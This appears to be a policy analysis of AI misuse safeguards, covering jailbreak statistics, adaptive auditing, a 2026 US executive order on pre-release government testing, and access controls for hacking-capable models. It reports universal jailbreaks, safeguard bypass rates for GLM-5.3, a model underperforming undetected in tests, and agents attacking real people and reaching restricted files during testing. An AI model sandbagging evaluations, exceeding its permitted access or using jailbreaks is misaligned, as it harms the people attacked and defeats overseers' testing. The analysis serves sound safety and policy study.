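The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but one person can publish a universal jailbreak that saves everyone else the work of finding it. In the example above, this would raise the model's added harm from $60 million to as much as $445 million a year. The number of attempts might rise too, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The proposed red team would search the internet and black markets for such jailbreaks, but it could easily miss one that circulates in a private group.

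The safety case also requires the red team to be more skilled, on average, than individual novices. That standard is too low once the public can use the model, because novices can copy the attacks the most skilled user discovers. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release partly because a larger pool of users may find and share new attacks.

Money raises a similar problem. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' paper may have almost $30,000, but FAR.AI's best result rules out only universal jailbreaks costing up to an estimated $14,000, and only for the attacks FAR.AI tried. A developer could not use that result alone to show that its safeguards would stop this novice.

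Another doubtful assumption is that novices would ask a guarded model the same questions, in the same order, as an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would look up easy facts elsewhere and jailbreak the model only for the steps where they were stuck. The safeguards would then delay the attacker less than the calculation assumes.

The argument also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in normal use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI later found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, which makes their claim less convincing.

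Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They are probably right, because a developer that uses it has to state its assumptions as numbers that others can dispute.

The method is best suited to slow, complicated attacks on models offered as a service. A fraudster may need only one convincing letter, so a response that takes a month comes far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats to future work. The method also can't support the release of an open-weight model, because it relies on repairs and access limits after release.

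### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Developers sometimes want a simpler statistic, such as the number of attacks that failed. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

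If a model's limits hold in all 300 test attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper limit.

This bound applies only if future attempts resemble the tested ones and do not influence each other. That may be reasonable for casual users who ask for a scam letter once, in plain words, and give up when the model refuses, but not for attackers who learn from each refusal. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all attacks that relied on fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over repeated attempts. A set of 300 fixed prompts would therefore mostly test attacks that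 already fail.

The count also depends on who judges the answers. The institute's first version counted a success when at least two of three AI judges agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added the newer Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judges to agree. A developer that reports zero failures should therefore also state how it defined a failure.

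Even a correct bound of 1% offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI's tests of Astra against adaptive attackers therefore count the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. This is a better measure for serious misuse, though it still depends on how good the attackers are.

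A small test can also miss rare but important weaknesses. Anthropic's production classifiers had one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 300 attempts would have about a 0.15% chance of finding one. But if someone found a jailbreak and shared it, other people could succeed on their first attempt until the developer fixed the problem.

### Auditors who adapt

Good testers also adapt, following up promising results and stopping when they think they have seen enough. This violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. An auditor who checks for a significant result after every attempt will eventually find one by chance, even if the system is sound. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that stays valid however the auditor chooses the next case and whenever they stop.

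The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 90% of attacks in every sizeable category. An auditor starts with $1 and bets that the true rate in some category is only 70%. Each blocked attack multiplies the auditor's money by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. After four successful attacks and five blocked ones, in any order, the auditor has about $23.

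If the developer's claim is true, the auditor's money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. So the auditor can reject the claim after these nine attempts with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, about 20 cases were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues also test the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a weak category within a fixed number of attempts. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used all of those attempts. Rejecting the claim means only that this auditor's strategy failed. That failure is evidence that the system has no weak category only if the strategy would eventually find any that existed. In the experiments, audits that used weak strategies often passed flawed systems.

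Zhou and colleagues tested the method on science questions and on a tool that extracts information from clinical notes. No one was trying to misuse either system. The clinical tool agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on such weak categories.

Applying the method to jailbreaks would be harder. In these experiments, a weakness had to affect at least 5% of cases to count, while a universal jailbreak may rely on a tiny fraction of the texts a user could type. An auditor could instead define the cases as the attacks people try, but the mix of attacks would change as soon as a working jailbreak began to spread.

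## Government review before release

A developer that pays for its own red team also decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. Governments that want a role in that decision have three options. Under voluntary testing, a developer can let government experts examine its model and can release it whatever they find. Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must have its model tested but doesn't need approval to release it. The third option gives a public body the power to stop or delay the release of a model it considers too dangerous.

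The US and UK governments rely on voluntary testing. The EU AI Act is close to the second design because it requires testing of models with systemic risk, but the developer does the testing. US senators have been drafting legislation that would let the government block releases, and in June 2026 the Trump administration briefly achieved much the same result with export controls.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

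President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review process for frontier models.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a nerve agent or write convincing scam letters.

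The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then consults other officials and decides which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", who get the model ahead of the public. The government and the developer choose these partners together to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models for defence.

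The last part of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under Section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on March 1 and to the public on April 1. It asks the government whether the executive order covers the model, and the NSA decides it does. Government testers can have access from January 30. If they discover on February 20 that the model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but it may still go ahead on March 1. WilmerHale's legal summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, confirms that the order gives the government no veto and leaves the timing of release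 to the developer.

Developers that refuse to take part could still be at a disadvantage. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order mentions no consequences for developers that stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. WilmerHale expects that some of the voluntary terms may end up in government contracts. A company that sells to federal agencies would then be less free to decline than one that sells only to consumers.

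### Thirty days instead of ninety

An earlier draft reportedly asked for access up to 90 days before release. The White House pulled that draft on May 21. According to Arnold & Porter, the president worried that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones. The signed order cut the window to 30 days.

Thirty days is enough for some useful testing. AISI needed six hours to find its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and evaluators can run most automated hacking tests within days. But thirty days is too short for a trial with human participants, such as Active Site's, which took eight weeks in the laboratory. The 90-day window would have been enough for such a trial only if the testers had everything ready in advance.

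A longer review window delays release and can also make the test results out of date. Developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before release, so a test three months ahead may examine a version quite different from the one the public gets. Testers can avoid this by examining the model early and then checking the final version, but the developer must be willing to leave that version unchanged for a few days.

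The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that storing in federal systems sensitive details about many models would create a target for attackers.

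### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration met its deadline. On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

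CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not read.

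The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government responded with 132 pages of records, which disclosed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

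Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials most. These are much weaker reasons for keeping the review procedure secret. Without revealing the tests, the government could publish details such as how long a review takes, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them.

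### The American and British testers

The United States already had a civilian testing body when Trump signed the order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, created under President Biden, had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The order added classified testing by national security agencies.

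On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), reports that the government hired and dismissed a director of the centre within days in April, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders can't learn from the centre which recent models it has evaluated or what it found.

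In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

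Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reports that anyone has changed a result. But nobody outside government could detect such interference, because the centre no longer publishes the results that would show it.

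CAISI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. AISI has continued to publish unflattering results about named companies' models, such as its study of cheating.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the cooperation of the developers it examines. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it describes three years of testing in partnership with industry. It says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to help establish good practice that could later become formal technical standards. AISI therefore provides evidence to companies and other governments but has no power to act on it.

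Government testing can also cause harm. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July.

### One agency as author and judge

The NSA helps write the benchmark and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The agency might designate a harmless model, which would delay the developer for no benefit, or miss a dangerous one. Developers also can't check whether the agency treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

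The order gives other agencies a role in designing the benchmark, so the NSA doesn't control the standard alone. However, the sentence naming the NSA's director as the decision-maker comes directly after the one about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director has the final say over both the threshold and the individual models. That reading would strengthen the objection.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. A centre would test the model against the classified benchmark and report that it exceeds the threshold, that it falls short or that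 the result is inconclusive. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but would have to do so with another organisation's findings on the record. Federal agencies already use a similar process to buy cloud services, in which independent assessors check the security and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which includes the memo's detailed costings, acknowledges that the extra step would require more time for agencies to coordinate but doesn't estimate how many days. It estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, for about 15 to 30 evaluations annually. The first-year cost would be at least three times CAISSI's budget. After that, each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million.

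The memo allows 20 to 30 staff-years for carrying out the evaluations, or roughly one staff-year for each. To finish an evaluation within the 30-day limit, about a dozen people would have to work on the same model full time. If two companies submitted models in the same week, the centres would need two such teams.

The proposal would make the testers independent of the developers, but their independence from the NSA is less clear because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work. The reports would also remain classified, so the public could not verify the improvement. Even so, a second team of specialists would be more likely to catch an error than the present arrangement, and the memo argues reasonably that CAISSI has too few people to do the job in 30 days.

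Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. He suggests in the memo that a partner should protect some part of critical infrastructure, be able to keep the model secure, log its use and gain no commercial advantage out of proportion to the public benefit. Drafting the criteria would cost about $2.5 million. Liu cites an earlier federal partnership on cyber defence, which never published clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies.

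### What happened when a developer said no

The government tried to stop a release ten days after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials failed to persuade the company to pause the release of its latest models. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5, or to transfer either within the United States. An official told Axios that the technology had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

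The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public had no access to the model for 18 days, although a group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers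 could not tell from that word what they would have to do to avoid similar controls.

Both sides of the debate about a veto can cite this case. A polite request failed, which supports the view that voluntary review can't stop a determined company. But the government could already stop a release in practice, using a law written for another purpose. Because that law is about foreign access, the restriction was poorly suited to the danger. It cut off hospitals and banks that might have used the models for defence, and no published rule set out what evidence the government needed or how long the restriction could last.

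### Bills and plans to replace the voluntary scheme

Congress could replace this improvised process with a statute. The main American proposals differ on whether the government could block a model and how far they would override state laws.

| Measure | Design | Latest reported status | Effect on US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing | In force; framework finalised in August 2026 | Does not address them |
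| Great American AI Act | Mandatory duties, no reported veto | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would override laws on developing models for three years |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Power to block | In negotiation, September 2026; no published text | Would override state AI laws |
| Australia's AI Standards legislation | Mandatory independent evaluation | Not passed, November 2026 | None |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4 to collect comments before introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how they protect its weights and how they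 respond to serious incidents. Breaches could lead to daily fines.

Most of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk, resembles the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would mainly turn state duties into federal ones and would do less to create a government test that every model must go through.

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, the three frontier laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft does not distinguish this from ordinary pre-emption. It would also displace California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. State laws on how people use or deploy a model would survive. That should protect most laws against fake intimate images, though some critics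 expect the draft to override more than its wording suggests.

Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. A single national rule would spare developers from following three laws at once, though the benefit may be modest because those laws are already so similar. The states would lose the freedom to respond if the federal rule proved too weak. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, the three-year pre-emption would include 2028, when Illinois is due to begin requiring independent audits of large developers.

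The Senate proposal would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

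By mid-September the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said that any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would leave out hacking ability, which is measured under the existing executive order. The draft would also override state AI laws, but without a text it is unclear which ones.

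The White House has moved towards self-regulation. In the autumn it reached an accord with six frontier developers and set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that under the force's plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could let industry leaders create their own body for safety and security standards. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. Such a body could write technical rules faster than Congress, but it would also let the companies that released the models decide how much testing was enough.

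Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that Australian officials justify stronger rules partly by the case of an OpenAI agent that got into files linked to an old Medicare data portal. That was a failure of control rather than misuse, but tests of hacking ability are relevant to both. The proposal does not yet specify which test methods would meet the requirement. Australia also has less leverage than the United States, because a developer that disliked the rules could keep its model out of the Australian market.

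### Whether a government should be able to say no

A voluntary scheme works best with developers that already want to be careful. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra were the companies' own decisions. A government veto adds protection only where a company would ignore a warning. Such a company may be short of money or afraid that a competitor will release first, and a scheme it can leave at any time does little to restrain it. The people its model might harm have no say in its decision.

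The argument is strongest for open-weight models. If a company offers a dangerous model as a service, the government can still demand restrictions after release, as it did with Fable 5. It cannot do so once a company has published the weights, so a warning before release achieves almost nothing if the developer ignores it.

Government review will also block safe models if its test makes mistakes. Suppose officials review 50 models, one of which would cause a catastrophe. The test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, officials would block 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so about six in seven blocks would be mistakes.

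Now suppose each mistaken block lasts a month and costs society $200 million in delayed benefits, for a total of $980 million. If the catastrophe would do $5 billion of damage, the power to block prevents an expected $4 billion of harm and is clearly worthwhile. If it would do only $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage in the American laws, the power prevents an expected $800 million and costs more than it saves. If officials resolved each case within a week, the mistakes would cost about $245 million and the power would be worthwhile again. These numbers are invented, and the example works only if a block averts the harm. But it suggests that a veto should be limited to very large dangers and should expire quickly unless officials find new evidence.

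Secrecy would make a veto harder to challenge. A company that goes to court over a classified test may be unable to see the evidence against its model, and a judge may hesitate to overrule an intelligence agency. The court review in the Senate draft would therefore offer companies little protection unless the bill also gave cleared lawyers and outside experts access to the test results.

Political pressure is a more serious worry because the government also buys AI and favours some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally supports the June order, but he warns in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that vague criteria give the executive wide discretion that it could use against companies. His warning is plausible because the administration that restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 had already designated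 Anthropic a supply chain risk in the dispute over military use, on which the courts have since split. A power to block releases would give officials another way to punish a developer that refused their contract terms.

A government veto would also require more specialists than the government has. At the higher end of the Federation of American Scientists' cost estimates, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for only a handful of evaluations a year. If too few specialists had to approve every frontier model, they would either delay harmless releases or approve models they had barely examined. Such hasty approvals could be worse than having no veto, since customers might treat them as proof of safety.

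These objections apply more to the current institutions than to the idea of a veto. The events of June showed that a government alarmed enough about a model will find some way to stop it, so a statute would mostly determine how. A law could limit the veto to a few catastrophic dangers, set a deadline for each decision and give the testing to a body with secure funding and a director whom the White House can't easily dismiss. Congress would need to build that body first, because a testing centre with no permanent leader and no published results isn't equipped to decide which models the public may use.

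## Controlling who gets access

A model's developer has to decide who may use it, whether or not a government reviews it. The choice is hardest when the model has skills that are both dangerous and valuable, such as finding weak points in a computer network.

### From internal use to open weights

A developer can keep a model to itself, publish it for everyone, or choose something in between. The wider the access, the fewer ways the developer has to respond when it discovers misuse.

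| Who has access | What the developer can still do about misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Stop all use, question the person responsible, retrain the model | A thief or dishonest employee may copy the weights |
| Selected partners | End a partner's access and ask it to investigate | A partner's employee may misuse the model or lose a password |
| Verified users | Suspend a customer whose identity it knows | Some applicants use false or stolen identities |
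| Anyone, through a service | Tighten filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | A banned user can open a new account |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | Warn the public and change the next version | Nobody can recall the copies |

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommended practices for developers from Partnership on AI, distinguishes similar types of release. It warns that after publishing weights, a developer effectively cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. Sharing weights with a limited group is also risky. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions Meta's Llama model, which somebody leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Partners cannot leak a model as easily if they use it on the developer's computers.

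In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually and looks for problems at each stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The Chinese developer Z.ai tried a much shorter version in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but let selected security partners use it in controlled environments during that time. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for hacking. Two weeks is enough to run automated tests, but rarely enough to repair the software in which a model finds flaws. A staged release also protects people only if the developer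 is willing to cancel the last stage.

### Checking who the user is

Under a trusted-access programme, a developer checks an applicant's identity and reason for needing a model, then gives approved users stronger models or looser filters. Security professionals are natural candidates because their work looks much like an attack. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, each offering its most capable models with classifiers that block less. OpenAI has a separate model for this work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June.

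Verifying users can work better than adjusting a filter for everyone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a filter stops 80% of malicious hacking requests but also blocks 10% of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 requests from unverified users, 1,000 are malicious. Removing the filter would let through 800 more malicious requests and 9,900 more legitimate ones, or about 12 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Among 100,000 requests from verified users, only ten are malicious. Removing the filter for them would let through eight more malicious requests and about 10,000 more legitimate ones, or about 1,250 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The filter could therefore be worth keeping for unverified users but not for verified ones.

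The benefit of verifying users depends on how well the check separates legitimate users from malicious ones. A criminal may steal a verified account, and a state can set up a company that looks like an ordinary security firm. Verified users can also do more damage per request, because they have a stronger model with fewer safeguards. The developer therefore still has to monitor what they do, although it knows whom to contact when something looks wrong.

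### Project Glasswing

The largest test of selective access began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company expected other developers, including some that might not be careful, to build similarly capable models soon, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

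Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Choosing such organisations made sense because a single fix in a widely used program can protect millions of people who have no access to the model. According to Fortune, the partners were also to share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic provided free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the reports.

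The announcement describes three discoveries that the maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times;
- a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

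For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it already knew about the flaw.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The total for flaws found does not show how many have been fixed. A flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and a long list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers who stole it.

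Critics questioned how much the restricted model added. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which are often more expensive and harder to get. Aisle, a security company, said its own AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. These claims fit Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws but less clearly better at finding them.

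If the critics are right, excluded defenders lose less than they might fear, but the partners also gain less of a head start. Keeping exploitation skills from the public still hinders attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs a working exploit and a defender can often fix a flaw without one.

### Defenders outside the programme

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control these tools. Z.ai has a commercial interest in saying this, but small organisations have a real grievance. A regional hospital benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, but those fixes don't cover an old booking system that a local contractor wrote.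 The hospital may also have nobody on staff who could pass a model developer's verification.

Selective access can also distort competition. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early use of the best model could help them win customers from smaller rivals. Choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem.

Anthropic's later changes reduced the unfairness by letting security teams apply for a tier that suits their work. But a private company still decides who qualifies. The company could make the process fairer by publishing its criteria, answering applications by a fixed deadline and letting rejected applicants appeal. For small organisations that can't use such a model safely, such as clinics, a verified security firm could scan their systems. This would cost money, but it would avoid giving every clinic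 access to a powerful hacking tool.

### Limits that survive a download

Account bans and separate filters don't work on a downloaded model, so the developer has to build limits into the weights or accept the risk. Partnership on AI recommends safety features that users can't easily remove, along with a licence that prohibits harmful uses. A licence may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not an anonymous gang.

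Refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in earlier open models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that safeguards had hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

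A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

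The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement since Kimi K3. This is probably because much of a model's hacking skill comes from its general ability to program. K3.1 Pro came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and knowledge of how software works is often enough to work out how to break it. Removing that knowledge too would make the model much less useful to honest programmers.

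Kimi K3.1 Pro still had substantial hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what attackers could get elsewhere. According to Moonshot, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7%, so someone who wanted a better hacking model could download that one.

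Removing training data is still harder to undo than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model. To undo Moonshot's cuts, a user has to supply the missing material and train the model on it. A skilled group may manage this, and the protection also fails if someone steals the version trained on the full data.

The method might work better against biological weapons if the dangerous knowledge is narrower and easier to separate from useful knowledge. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of virology could also hinder students and scientists who fight disease.

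### How long restrictions buy time

Restricting access to the best models protects the public only until a model with similar skills becomes available without restrictions. Researchers estimate this delay by finding when a closed model first scored as well on tests as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* each use a general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, while AISI gives models its own hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

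| Estimate | Skills tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

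The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. Open models do relatively well on public tests, perhaps because some developers train on similar questions, so those tests may understate the gap. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, and its later results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since July. Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four.

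These figures start from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a trusted partner could have a longer head start than they suggest. For Glasswing, though, the head start was short, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

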